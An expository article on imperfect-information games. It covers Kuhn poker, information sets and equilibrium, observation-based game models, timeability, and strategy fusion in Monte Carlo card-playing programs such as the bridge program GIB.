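# Information states and behavioural strategies in games with imperfect information

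## Games in which players see different things

A game has imperfect information when at least one player must at some point act without knowing everything that has happened so far. Poker is such a game because each player holds cards that the others cannot see, whereas in chess both players see every move. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, puts negotiations and auctions in the same class as poker. A player in these games must rely on its own record of what it has done and observed, which is called its information state. Often a player does best by acting at random with carefully chosen probabilities, and a behavioural strategy is a rule that gives such probabilities for each information state.

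Ordinary poker, with 2,598,960 possible five-card hands, is much too large to work through on paper. In 1950, Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduced the pack to three cards and the betting to a single chip. This game, now called Kuhn poker, is small enough to solve completely, and good play in it still involves bluffing.

### The rules of Kuhn poker

The pack holds a Jack, a Queen and a King, ranked from low to high. Each of the two players first puts in one chip, the ante. The dealer gives each player one card face down and sets the third aside unseen.

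Player 1 acts first and either checks, which adds nothing to the stakes, or bets one chip. After a check, player 2 has the same choice. A player who faces a bet must either fold, which forfeits the ante, or call, which matches the bet by adding one chip. If nobody folds, the players show their cards and the higher card wins. Players may not raise, so only five betting sequences are possible. The table lists player 1's net gain or loss in chips for each.

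| Betting | Player 1 has the higher card | Player 1 has the lower card |
|---|---|---|
| check, check | +1 | −1 |
| check, bet, fold | −1 | −1 |
| check, bet, call | +2 | −2 |
| bet, fold | +1 | +1 |
| bet, call | +2 | −2 |

Whatever player 1 wins, player 2 loses, which makes the game zero-sum. After a fold the cards make no difference to the payoff.

### The game tree

Game theorists treat an event that no player decides, such as the deal, as a move by chance. Chance is a fictitious extra player that picks its actions with fixed probabilities known to everyone. The deal is the only chance move in Kuhn poker, and it has six results, each with probability 1/6: JQ, JK, QJ, QK, KJ and KQ, where the first letter is player 1's card and the second is player 2's.

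A history is the full sequence of events from the start of the game to some point, including events that some or all players cannot see. For example, "QJ, check, bet" is a history in which player 1 has the Queen and has checked, and player 2 has the Jack and has bet. Neither player knows this full history during play, since each knows only one of the two cards.

The histories form a tree, in which each history branches into those that can come directly after it. At the root nothing has happened yet, and six branches lead from it to the six deals. After each deal, player 1 checks or bets, which makes twelve histories at which player 2 moves. Player 2 also has two options each time, which makes 24 more histories. The game is over in 18 of them. In the other six, player 2 has answered a check with a bet, and player 1 must fold or call, which adds the last twelve. The tree has 55 histories in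 total. Thirty are terminal histories, at which play ends, and these are the thirty "possible plays" that Kuhn counted.

A payoff is the number that a player receives at a terminal history. At "QJ, check, bet, call", the payoffs are +2 for player 1 and −2 for player 2. Some textbooks build a game from the nodes (points) of its tree, and others from the sequences of events that lead to those nodes. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that the two constructions are equivalent. He considers sequences the cleaner foundation, and nodes closer to what a computer program stores.

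### What each player can tell apart

So far, the tree shows the game as it would appear to an onlooker who sees both hands. To represent what each player knows, we group the histories at which that player acts into information sets. All histories in an information set give the player the same information state, so the player cannot tell them apart.

Suppose player 2 holds the King and player 1 has just checked. The deal was either JK or QK, and nothing player 2 has seen settles which. The histories "JK, check" and "QK, check" therefore belong to one information set. Had player 1 bet, player 2 would have seen the bet, so "JK, bet" belongs to a different set. Player 2 has six information sets in all:

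| Player 2's card | After a check | After a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | QJ, check; KJ, check | QJ, bet; KJ, bet |
| Queen | JQ, check; KQ, check | JQ, bet; KQ, bet |
| King | JK, check; QK, check | JK, bet; QK, bet |

Player 1 also has six information sets: three for the opening move, one for each card, and three for the decision after player 1 checks and player 2 bets. With a Queen, for instance, player 1 cannot distinguish QJ from QK at the start, nor "QJ, check, bet" from "QK, check, bet" later. Every information set in the game contains two histories. The same actions must be available at both, as Farina points out, because a player always knows its own options and could otherwise use them to tell the histories apart.

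A game's information sets can change while its tree, probabilities and payoffs stay the same. Farina gives three variations. If the dealer tells player 1 what player 2 holds, each of player 1's information sets splits into two sets of one history each, giving him twelve in total. If player 2 may not look at her own card, she can tell situations apart only by player 1's action, and her six sets merge into two sets of six histories each. In the third variation, player 1 may look at his card only if he checks. His opening move then has a single information set containing all six deals, while the three sets for his second decision remain. A game in which every information set contains just one history has perfect information.

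### Strategies, equilibrium and the value of the game

A pure strategy fixes one action at each of a player's information states. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information states with two actions at each, and so has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. The web page *Kuhn Poker Description*, which sets the game up for a solver program, lists 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of pure strategies.

Kuhn himself counted 64 plans for player 2 but only 27 for player 1. If player 1 opens with a bet when holding the King, player 1 never has to answer a bet with that card, so Kuhn treated plans that differ only in that unused instruction as the same. Each card then allows three plans (bet, check and fold, check and call), and three cards allow 3³ = 27. Many of the plans are plainly poor, since nobody should fold a King or call a bet with a Jack. Kuhn used arguments like these to reduce the problem to eight plans for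 player 1 and four for player 2.

One way to define a solution to a game is as an equilibrium point, now called a Nash equilibrium. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines this as a choice of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy earns the highest expected payoff available against the others' strategies. No player can then gain by changing strategy alone.

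No pair of pure strategies has this property in Kuhn poker. If player 2 never bets the Jack after a check, a player 1 holding the Queen knows that any bet comes from the King, and folds. Player 2 would then gain by betting the Jack, because player 1 would fold the Queen. If player 2 always bets the Jack, player 1 does better to call with the Queen, and the bluff loses two chips every time where a check would have lost one. Player 2 therefore has to choose randomly between betting and checking the Jack.

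In one equilibrium that Kuhn found, player 1 always checks at the opening move. If player 2 then bets, player 1 calls with the King, folds the Jack, and calls with the Queen one time in three. After a check, player 2 always bets the King, never bets the Queen, and bets the Jack one time in three. If player 1 were to bet instead, player 2 would call with the King, fold the Jack, and call with the Queen one time in three. Player 1's expected payoffs are as follows.

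| Deal | JQ | JK | QJ | QK | KJ | KQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff to player 1 | −1 | −1 | +2/3 | −4/3 | +4/3 | +1 |

The entry for QJ, for example, combines two cases. Player 2 checks the Jack with probability 2/3, and player 1 then wins one chip. Player 2 bluffs with probability 1/3, and player 1 then either calls (probability 1/3) and wins two chips or folds (probability 2/3) and loses one, for an average of zero. The six entries add up to −1/3, and each deal has probability 1/6, so player 1's expected payoff is −1/18.

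In this equilibrium, player 2 cannot gain by bluffing with the Jack more or less often. Checking the Jack loses one chip for certain. Betting it loses two chips against a King. Against a Queen, betting wins one chip two times in three and loses two chips one time in three, for an average of zero. Player 1 checks every card, so the King and the Queen are equally likely, and betting also loses one chip on average.

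Player 1 has many other equilibrium strategies. According to Kuhn, player 1 may open with a bet on the King with any probability, provided that it bets the Jack one third as often and adjusts its calls with the Queen to match. Player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy. Player 1's choice of equilibrium strategy does not affect the expected result because, as Nash observed, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-person zero-sum game. Player 1's expected payoff, called the value of the game, is −1/18, an average loss of one chip every eighteen hands.

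Kuhn thought it plausible that player 1's disadvantage comes from having to act first. The disadvantage also depends on the stakes. If the bet is twice the ante, the game's value is zero and player 1 never bluffs.

A player who ignores what its actions reveal does worse. *Kuhn Poker Description* considers a naive player 1 who always opens with a bet on the King and never with one on the Jack. Against an opponent who adapts, player 1's expected payoff falls to −1/9, twice the equilibrium loss. All of the extra loss comes from hands in which player 1 holds the King. Player 2 learns to fold the Queen to every bet, so player 1 wins exactly one chip with the King, compared with an average of 7/6 in equilibrium.

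### Imperfect and incomplete information

The lecture notes *Bayesian Games* set out the traditional distinction between imperfect and incomplete information. A player has imperfect information if it is uncertain about earlier actions, and incomplete information if it is uncertain about the payoffs. Kuhn poker has imperfect but complete information, because both players know the pack, the rules and the payoff at each of the thirty terminal histories, but do not know one earlier action, the deal.

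A firm that does not know whether its competitor has high or low costs may have seen every move so far and still be unable to write down the payoffs of the game it is playing. The economist John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, showed how to treat such cases with existing tools. His method adds a chance move at the start of the game that draws each player's type, meaning whatever that player privately knows about itself, such as its costs. Each player sees only its own type. This turns the firm's ignorance of the payoffs into ignorance of an earlier move. The firm knows the whole tree, with the payoffs for a high-cost competitor on some branches and those for a low-cost competitor on others, but does not know which branch it is on. The equilibria of the original game are the Nash equilibria of the enlarged one.

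The deal in Kuhn poker is a lottery of this kind, with the cards as types. Harsanyi's construction requires every player to know the lottery's probabilities. Shuffling the pack guarantees this in poker, but two firms may disagree about how common high costs are, and then the assumption does not hold.

### The origin of the tree model

The extensive form of a game describes it by its tree and information sets. The normal form is the table of payoffs for every combination of pure strategies, which for Kuhn poker has 4,096 entries. John von Neumann was the first to separate the two clearly, according to the article *Von Neumann and Game Theory* (2004).

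The extensive form was originally described using sets rather than a drawn tree. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked with sets of complete plays and described information by partitions, which divide those sets into parts that do not overlap. In these terms, Kuhn poker starts as a set of thirty plays. The deal divides it into six sets of five, and a check after the deal QJ narrows five plays to three. Player 1 sees only one card, so their partition after the deal is coarser, with three sets of ten.

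Kuhn represented the same content as a tree in 1950 and gave a fuller account in 1953. His model quickly replaced the older and more cumbersome one, according to the publisher's description of Kuhn (2003), *Lectures on the Theory of Games*. Kuhn's model was also more general. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2003) point out in *Trees and Decisions* that von Neumann and Morgenstern required all histories in an information set to have the same number of predecessors, so a player always knew how many moves had gone before. Kuhn poker meets that condition, but Kuhn's tree can also represent games that don't, such as those in which a player cannot tell whether someone else has already moved.

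## How an information state is built from actions and observations

We built the information sets of Kuhn poker by going through the histories one by one and checking what the player to move had seen. The finished tree records only the resulting groups of histories, not what each player observed, when they observed it, or who else observed it.

*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) proposed the factored-observation stochastic game, a model that lists the observations explicitly. Information states and information sets then follow from a short rule. "Stochastic" refers to chance, and "factored" to the division of every observation into a public and a private part.

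### The model

A factored-observation stochastic game moves in steps from one world state to the next. A world state completely describes the current situation, including whatever the players cannot see. The table lists the parts of the model, where w is the current world state, a is the players' actions and w′ is the next world state.

| Part of the model | What it specifies | In Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
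| World states | Every possible situation, including an initial one | The undealt pack; then the two cards and the betting so far |
| Player function | Who acts in each world state: nobody, one player or several | Nobody at the deal, then player 1, then player 2, then sometimes player 1 again |
| Legal actions | What each acting player may do | Check or bet; fold or call |
| Transition function T(w, a) | The probability of each next world state | 1/6 for each deal; every later step is certain |
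| Reward function R(w, a) | What each player gains at this step | Zero until the hand ends, then the net gain or loss |
| Observation function O(w, a, w′) | What each player observes after the step | Privately, its own card; publicly, the betting and any cards shown at the end |

The actions of all players at one step make up a joint action. A player with nothing to decide takes a dummy action called a no-op. At each step, the acting players choose their actions, the transition function draws the next world state, and every player receives an observation and a reward. This repeats until the game reaches a terminal world state. A player's payoff is the sum of its rewards, which it may not observe during play. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a thief who steals a wallet without looking inside.

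Player i's observation has a private part, which only player i receives, and a public part, which every player receives. Player i can tell the two parts apart, so it knows which part of its observation the other players have also seen.

A history in this model is an alternating sequence of world states and joint actions that begins at the initial state. Several histories can lead to the same world state, as when two chess games reach the same position by playing moves in a different order. In Kuhn poker each history has its own world state, so "QJ, check, bet" can denote both the history and its world state.

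The transition function contains all the randomness in the game. One can equally assign the randomness to a chance player, as *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) does.

An older model, the partially observable stochastic game, is the special case in which the public part is always empty and all players act in every state after the initial one. It is common in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Any factored game can be converted into this form by combining both parts of each player's observation into a single private message and giving idle players a no-op. The conversion preserves the players' information, choices and outcomes, but removes the label that marks some of the information as public.

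Some definitions of the older model, including the one Garrido-Merchán uses, make the observations random. This adds nothing essential, because a hidden variable in the world state can determine in advance which signal a player will receive.

### Building the record

Player i's information state sᵢ begins as an empty sequence. The player appends each action it takes and each observation it receives, so sᵢ becomes sᵢa after an action a and sᵢO after an observation O. Players do not record no-ops, and they never erase an entry.

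In the example hand, player 1 holds the Queen, player 2 holds the Jack, and the betting goes check, bet, call. The table shows what each player appends at each step.

| Event | Player 1 appends | Player 2 appends |
|---|---|---|
| The deal | Observation: Queen; cards dealt | Observation: Jack; cards dealt |
| Player 1 checks | Action: check. Observation: player 1 checked | Observation: player 1 checked |
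| Player 2 bets | Observation: player 2 bet | Action: bet. Observation: player 2 bet |
| Player 1 calls | Action: call. Observation: player 1 called; Queen against Jack | Observation: player 1 called; Queen against Jack |

When player 1 has to answer the bet, its information state is the first three entries in its column. The check appears there twice, once as player 1's own action and once as a public observation. In Kuhn poker, recording the player's own action adds no information because all betting is public. Some other games have actions that nobody observes, and only the player's own entry records them.

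The same record divides into two parts. Player 1's private history consists of the Queen and its own check. The public observations are that the cards were dealt, that player 1 checked and that player 2 bet. The information state contains both, in the order they occurred.

The information state is often called an "action-observation history". Battigalli and Generoso (2022), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, call the whole record a "personal history". Some authors use "private history" for the whole information state, but *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) distinguishes a player's private history from the "common history" that all players share.

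### From records to information sets

Let sᵢ(h) be the information state that player i has at history h. The information set that belongs to a state s is then

I(s) = {h : sᵢ(h) = s},

the set of all histories that leave player i with exactly that record. For player 1's record before it answers the bet, these are "QJ, check, bet" and "QK, check, bet", the same pair that inspection of the tree gave.

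The definition also applies to players who are not currently acting. After the deal QJ, player 1 moves first, but player 2 already has an information state that contains the Jack. The corresponding information set is {QJ, KJ}. Counting such sets, each player has 13 information sets before the hand ends: one before the deal, three after it, six after player 1's first action, and three after a check and a bet. Each player acts at six of them and waits at the other seven.

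Removing the last entry from any non-empty record leaves exactly one shorter record, so a player's information states form a tree. Player 1's tree first branches into three, one for each card. On the Queen's branch, a check can lead to three observations: player 2 bets, player 2 checks and shows the Jack, or player 2 checks and shows the King. Once two records differ at some entry, they stay different no matter what is appended. A player who keeps such a record therefore has perfect recall, which means the player never forgets earlier information or their own actions.

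### A player who keeps only the latest observation

In *Problems with the EFG formalism*, Kovarik and Lisy (2019) compare this with a player who has no memory. Each of that player's information sets contains all histories that end in the same observation.

A player that remembers only its latest observation would do badly at Kuhn poker. When player 2 acts, its latest observation is player 1's check or bet, so it has forgotten its own card. Its six information sets merge into the same two as in Farina's variation, where player 2 may not look at her card. Player 1 can still tell its cards apart at the opening move, but its three information sets for the second decision merge into one, so it would have to call as often with the Jack as with the King.

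Better observations can make up for a lack of memory. Kovarik and Lisy describe a referee who recites all the moves of a chess game before each turn. If every observation contains the player's entire record, a player who keeps only the latest one loses nothing and has the same information sets as a player who writes everything down. Kovarik and Lisy still prefer to build up the record from separate observations, because this shows how the player learned what it knows.

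Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which the player gets no help from a referee. A player in a corridor of four cells observes only whether there is a wall directly to its left and directly to its right, so the two middle cells look the same. A player who has kept track of its steps can work out which of them it is in, but a memoryless player cannot.

### Why a player records its own actions

Because a player chooses its own actions, it may need to record only its observations, depending on how it chooses those actions.

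Suppose a player secretly puts a coin under the left or the right cup, hears a bell that sounds the same either way, and must then say where the coin is. If its pure strategy is "left", it can work out the answer from the strategy. If it chose a cup at random with equal probabilities, it can't work out the answer from the strategy or the bell, so it needs a record of which cup it chose.

*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) explains that in a team of decision-makers who each see only part of a situation, a player following a fixed plan can reconstruct all its actions from its observations. The plan determines the first action, the plan and the first observation determine the second, and so on. A pure strategy can therefore be a rule that maps sequences of observations to actions. If the player chooses randomly, any combination of actions and observations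 can occur, and the rule has to cover them all.

Leaving a player's own actions out of the information state can greatly reduce the number of entries in a pure strategy. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) gives a pure strategy for the MA-Tiger problem, which has three actions and two possible observations. For the first three decisions, the strategy needs one entry for each of the 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation sequences. If the sequences also included the player's own actions, there would be 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 of them.

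A player can reconstruct its past actions from its plan only if it has followed the plan. If it takes the wrong action by mistake and then relies on the plan, it will misremember what it did. Recording the actions avoids this problem and works for every kind of strategy, so the general definition includes them.

### Why the record must reveal the legal actions

A strategy assigns probabilities to actions at each information state, so the information state must determine which actions are available. Otherwise, the strategy might prescribe a bet at a history with that record where betting is not allowed. Farina requires all histories in an information set to have the same available actions, and here that requirement applies to all histories with the same record.

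Kovařík and colleagues therefore assume that each player can always deduce its legal actions from its record. Nobody acts in the initial state of their model, so every record starts with an observation, which can include the player's first legal actions. In Kuhn poker, players can deduce their legal actions from the betting so far. After a check and a bet, player 1 knows that it may fold or call.

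Battigalli and Generoso also require that the latest message a player receives during play be enough on its own to determine what the player may do. In an online auction, the message might be that the first bid was $100 and the next must be at least $101. Even a player who has forgotten everything else can then make a legal move, so Battigalli and Generoso can describe the rules of a game separately from the players' memories. Blind chess, in which players do not see the board, is a difficult case because a player who has lost track of the position may attempt an illegal move. They suggest a rule that lets players give any instruction, so that the set of permitted instructions is always the same, but makes a player who instructs an illegal chess move lose the game.

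Kovarik and Lisy also require that a player be able to deduce whether it is its turn, whether the game has ended and, at the end, its own payoff. They do not require this for the other players' legal actions, which in most card games depend on cards that the player cannot see.

### Observations and the passing of time

In a factored-observation stochastic game, every player receives an observation at every step, even if it reveals only that something has happened. A player can therefore count the steps, so all histories in one information set must have the same number of steps. Von Neumann and Morgenstern imposed this restriction on their games, and Kuhn removed it in his tree model.

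The restriction is related to memory. Classical information sets cover only the histories where a player acts. *A characterization of von Neumann games in terms of memory* proves that they can be extended to every history in the tree, with players always remembering what they knew before, if and only if the histories in each information set have the same number of predecessors and players remember, at each of their own decisions, what they knew at earlier ones. Battigalli and Bonanno (1999), in *Synchronic Information, Knowledge and Common Knowledge in Extensive Games*, had already specified each player's information at every node for games of this kind with perfect recall.

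Kovarik and Lisy also examine the alternative, in which an empty observation leaves no entry in the record. A player may then be unaware that a step has taken place. Battigalli and Generoso give the example of a committee whose chair, Ann, can refer a decision directly to Dave or ask Bob and Chloe to vote first. If both vote for a certain option, the decision also goes to Dave. He receives the same message in both cases, that it is his turn to choose L or R. Since he hears nothing during a vote, he cannot tell whether one took place.

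If Dave had received even a bare notice that Ann had moved, he could have worked out what happened by counting his messages. One would mean that Ann came straight to him, and two would mean that Bob and Chloe had voted. A model with an observation at every step can still represent the committee if it includes a waiting step. When Ann refers the matter directly to Dave, the model holds back his message until the time it would have arrived after a vote. Dave then counts the same number of steps in both cases, so he cannot tell from the count whether there was a vote.

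Kovarik and Lisy use the same repair in their "sneaking game", in which a player creeps up on an opponent without knowing whether it has the skill to go unnoticed. If the player goes unnoticed, it attacks at once. If it is noticed, the opponent may run away or lay an ambush, and the player attacks only after the ambush is in place. A quick attack works well against an unaware opponent and badly against an ambush, so it matters that the player cannot tell the two cases apart. If the player records each moment separately, the opponent's extra move reveals the ambush. Adding a dummy step before the attack on an unaware opponent hides this difference.

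### A game that no clock can fit

Some trees cannot be repaired in this way. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2018) starts with a simple example, in which a coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether it went first or second, and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. In the tree, neither player can tell which position it is in, so each expects to earn 1/2 whatever it guesses.

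Suppose an organiser runs this game by asking the first player at time 1 and the second at time 2. Any player with a watch can then guess correctly. To prevent this, the organiser would have to ask player 1 at a fixed time t₁ and player 2 at a fixed time t₂, regardless of who goes first. This is impossible because t₁ must be earlier than t₂ when player 1 goes first and later when player 2 does.

Jakobsen and colleagues call a game timeable if each history can be assigned a time such that every history comes at least one unit after its predecessor and all histories in an information set have the same time. A quick test is to shrink each information set to a single point and draw an arrow from one point to another whenever play can pass directly from the first to the second. The game is timeable exactly when the arrows contain no cycle. In the coin game, one arrow leads from player 1 to player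 2 and another leads back, so the game is not timeable. If player 1 instead takes part only when the coin shows heads, and then goes first, the second arrow disappears, and the organiser can ask player 1 at time 1 and player 2 always at time 2.

Both players in the original game could guess at the same moment, but this fails if the second player gets to guess only when the first has guessed correctly. Random times do not give an exact solution either, because each player's time would need the same distribution whether that player went first or second. Each player's average time would then have to be at least one unit earlier than the other's, which is impossible.

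Random times can come close, however. The organiser picks a whole number i from 1 to N − 1 uniformly at random, then asks the first player at time i and the second at time i + 1. A player learns something only if asked at time 1 or time N, so with probability (N − 3)/(N − 1), or 98% for N = 101, neither player learns anything. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that every game has approximate timings of this kind, though some games need extremely long ones. For any r, there is a game whose timing takes at least as long as a tower of r exponents (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), and this tower grows as the permitted leak of information shrinks.

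In the coin game each player acts only once and forgets nothing, so imperfect recall does not cause the difficulty. Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that games without an exact timing cannot model any real strategic situation. Their conclusion depends on the players having some sense of time. A program that has no clock and runs only when someone asks it a question could play the coin game exactly as the game tree specifies.

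Kovařík and colleagues also regard cyclic games as an artefact of the tree model, but they point out a milder kind of untimeable game. Suppose that, before the opponent moves, one player may eat another cookie each time it rolls a six, for as long as it keeps rolling sixes. The number of steps before the opponent's turn has no upper limit, so no fixed time for that turn is late enough. Allowing the steps to become shorter and shorter would solve this problem.

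### Putting simultaneous moves in sequence

Several players can act at once in a factored-observation stochastic game, but only one acts at each history of a game tree. The tree represents simultaneous moves by placing them in an arbitrary order and hiding the earlier ones from the players who move later.

In the tree for Bob and Chloe's vote, for example, Bob votes first. The game then moves to an intermediate world state that stores his vote, which Chloe does not observe. Chloe votes next, and her two possible histories at that point, one for each of Bob's possible votes, belong to the same information set. An automatic step produces the next regular world state, along with the rewards and observations, only after both have voted. Chloe could equally well go first, because knowing whether the other player has already voted is of no use to a player who cannot see that vote.

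Garrido-Merchán explains that the opposite conversion is just as simple. A model where everyone moves at once can represent a game with turns if the world state includes whose turn it is and the other players can choose only a no-op. Neither conversion changes the value of any combination of strategies.

### From the model to the tree and back

A factored-observation stochastic game can be unrolled by putting any simultaneous moves in sequence and then laying out all its histories as a tree. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the result is always a timeable game tree with perfect recall, and that every such tree arises from some factored-observation stochastic game.

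The first half follows from how players build their records. They never erase an entry, which gives perfect recall. They receive an observation at every step, so histories with the same record have the same number of steps, and this number can serve as the time.

For the second half, one starts with a tree and constructs a game that unrolls into it:

1. Wherever the timing skips a unit between a history and its successor, insert a waiting step. This at most squares the number of histories.
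2. Turn each history into a world state. The actions at that history become the legal actions, the probabilities of chance moves become transition probabilities, and the payoffs become rewards at the end.
3. Whenever a player has to act, let its observation name the information set it has reached. Between turns, let it observe only that another step has passed.

After the first instruction, all histories in an information set are the same number of steps from the start. The third instruction therefore doesn't let a player use the number of steps to learn anything that the original information sets were meant to hide.

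Garrido-Merchán proves a single-player version of the correspondence between information sets and histories of actions and observations. When a partially observable environment is unrolled into a game tree, two nodes lie in the same information set if and only if the player has the same history at both. Conversely, a one-player tree with perfect recall can be converted into a partially observable environment by treating its nodes as states and its information sets as observations.

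With several players, a classical tree does not determine a unique game of observations. Kovarik and Lisy describe a bet on a card, A or B, that a referee turns face up. Player 1 has one second to decide whether to bet a dollar, and then player 2 has one second to do the same. Player 2 might see the card from the start or have to keep its eyes closed until its turn. The classical tree is the same in both cases because it describes player 2's information only when player 2 acts. But player 2 has two seconds to think about the card in the first case and only one in the second.

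To preserve the difference, Kovařík and colleagues add information sets to the tree for the players who are waiting, along with sets that group all histories with the same public observations.

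## Why a strategy depends on the information state and not on the full history

In Kuhn poker, player 1 acts at twelve histories but only six information states. There are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to assign one action to each history, but player 1 can carry out only 64 of them, its pure strategies. The others would require it to act differently depending on which of two cards the opponent holds, which it cannot see.

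### The argument and its premises

The restriction follows from two premises:

1. A player's choice can depend only on what the player can distinguish when it chooses.
2. Two histories in one information set leave the player with the same record, so it cannot distinguish them.

The player must therefore take each action with the same probability at both histories. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, state this as a formal condition. If σᵢ(a | h) is the probability that player i takes action a at history h, then

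σᵢ(a | h) = σᵢ(a | h′) whenever sᵢ(h) = sᵢ(h′).

A strategy that meets this condition is feasible. A rule whose only input is the information state always meets it, because it produces the same output whenever the information state is the same.

The second premise is true by the definition of an information set, but a modeller can draw the sets wrongly. A poker player, for example, may notice a crease on the back of the King or an opponent's habit of hesitating before a bluff. Once the modeller adds these observations to the player's record, the histories they distinguish fall into different information sets.

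What a player can infer about hidden cards depends only on its information state, so inference does not contradict the first premise. In the equilibrium described earlier, player 2 bets every King but only one Jack in three, so a player 1 who holds the Queen and faces a bet can infer that player 2 is three times as likely to hold the King as the Jack. Player 1 works this out from its own card, the betting and what it knows about player 2's strategy, all of which are the same whether player 2 holds the Jack or the King. It therefore reaches the same conclusion even when player 2 is bluffing.

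Choosing at random does not help either. A player who rolls a die to decide whether to call may happen to call against the Jack and fold against the King, but the probability of calling is the same in both cases. It could differ only if the roll were correlated with player 2's card, and the roll would then be an observation of that card.

### A guess about an unseen coin

Someone tosses a fair coin where the player cannot see it. The player can either stop and receive 0.7, or continue and guess how the coin landed, receiving 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

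| Plan | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Go on and guess heads | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Go on and guess tails | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Go on and always guess right (not feasible) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a program solves the heads case and the tails case separately, as two games in which the player knows the coin. Going on earns 1 in each game, so the program assigns it a value of 1 and selects it over stopping. In the real game, a player who guesses heads with probability p earns p on average if the coin shows heads and 1 − p if it shows tails, which averages to 0.5 for every p. Going on is therefore worth only 0.5, and the player should stop.

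Strategy fusion is the error of combining strategies made for separate histories into a plan that no player could follow. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) traces the idea to work on bridge by Ian Frank and David Basin, whose report *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996) examined search methods for that game.

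Strategy fusion does not always lead to a wrong move. Long and colleagues give two conditions under which it does. One part of the tree must contain moves that win in some cases and lose in others, and another part must offer a move that is reliably better. If stopping were worth only 0.3, the program would still overestimate the value of going on as 1 instead of 0.5, but going on would be the right choice.

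The error can also make a position look worse than it is, if the opponent is the one given the impossible strategy. In an example from Arjonilla and colleagues, player 1 can either leave and lose 0.6 or play rock-paper-scissors for a stake of 1 against an opponent who does not see player 1's choice. If each of player 1's three choices is solved separately, player 1 loses 1 every time, because the opponent answers rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, so leaving seems better. In fact, the opponent must use the same probabilities against all three choices, and player 1 can expect to break even by playing.

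### What an extra observation is worth

The coin example also gives a way to price information. Let u(a, w) be the payoff from plan a when the hidden fact is w. A player who learns w before choosing gets the average over w of the best payoff in each case. A player who does not learn it gets the best single average:

E[maxₐ u(a, w)] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a, w)].

The difference between the two sides is the value of the observation. In the coin game, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.7, so seeing the coin before the first decision is worth 0.3. A player who has already continued would gain 0.5 from seeing it.

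Partial information can be worth nothing. Suppose the player gets a hint that is right with probability q, where q is at least one half. Following the hint earns q, which is better than stopping only if q is above 0.7. A hint that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing here, and one that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.1.

When there is an opponent, the calculation must include the opponent's response. In one variation of Kuhn poker, the dealer tells player 1 which card player 2 holds, and player 2 knows that player 1 has been told. Player 1 now wins one chip whenever player 2 has the Jack and loses one whenever player 2 has the King. If player 2 has the Queen, player 1 always bets with the King and bets a third of the time with the Jack, and player 2 calls two-thirds of the bets. Player 1 then averages +5/3 with the King and −1 with the Jack. Player 1's average payoffs over the six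 possible deals add up to 2/3, so seeing the card raises the value of the game by a sixth of a chip per hand, from −1/18 to 1/9.

In a two-person zero-sum game, an extra observation never lowers the payoff a player can guarantee, since the player can ignore it. In other games it can hurt the player, because others may refuse to deal with someone who has that information. For example, an insurer would not sell fire insurance to an owner who knew whether the house would burn down.

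### Perfect-information Monte Carlo sampling

Many game-playing programs commit strategy fusion deliberately, because a game is much easier to solve with the cards face up. Their method is perfect-information Monte Carlo sampling, which David Levy proposed for bridge in 1989. To choose a move, the program does the following:

1. Deal the unseen cards at random, in a way that fits the player's information state.
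2. For each legal move, make that move and work out the result if everyone sees all the cards from then on.
3. Repeat this for many deals and add up each move's results.
4. Play the move with the highest total.

The current move is the same in every sampled deal, as feasibility requires, but from the next move on each deal has its own plan. In the coin game, the program goes on because it scores that move at 1, but at the next decision both guesses score 0.5. Drawing more samples does not help, because the program still solves each one separately.

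For the same reason, the method assigns no value to gathering information. Suppose the player could look at the coin before guessing, but doing so reduced the payoff by 0.1. Looking would be the best plan, with a payoff of 0.9, but the program assigns a value of 1 to guessing without looking, so it doesn't look.

Ginsberg (2001), in *GIB*, describes the same mistake in a bridge program. The declarer, who plays one side's two hands, must deal with a missing Queen. One line of play works if the left-hand opponent has the Queen, and a second works if the right-hand opponent has it. A third puts off the guess, and a fourth works in both cases. The program correctly scores the first two at one half and the fourth at 1. But it also scores the third at 1, so it chooses at random between the third and the fourth, even though only the fourth always works.

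In Kuhn poker, the method produces a predictable player. Suppose it plays as player 2 and samples player 1's two possible cards equally often. It never bluffs with the Jack, because player 1 would always call if they could see it. It always calls a bet with the Queen, because calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King, for an average of zero, while folding loses one. An opponent who knows these habits can stop bluffing and bet only with the King. The equal weights are a separate fault, related to how a position's value depends on play elsewhere in the tree.

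Long and colleagues measured how much worse the method does than equilibrium play. Against an equilibrium player, the method earned the full value of the game from either seat. Against an opponent who played the best reply to it, it lost 0.083 chips per hand as player 1, where equilibrium play loses 0.056, and 0.166 as player 2, where equilibrium play wins 0.056.

### Results in bridge and skat

Despite these faults, the method has produced very strong card-playing programs. Ginsberg tested his program, GIB, on the 180 declarer problems in the training software Bridge Master, with 50 sampled deals per decision. It solved 100, and an older commercial program, Bridge Baron, solved 33.

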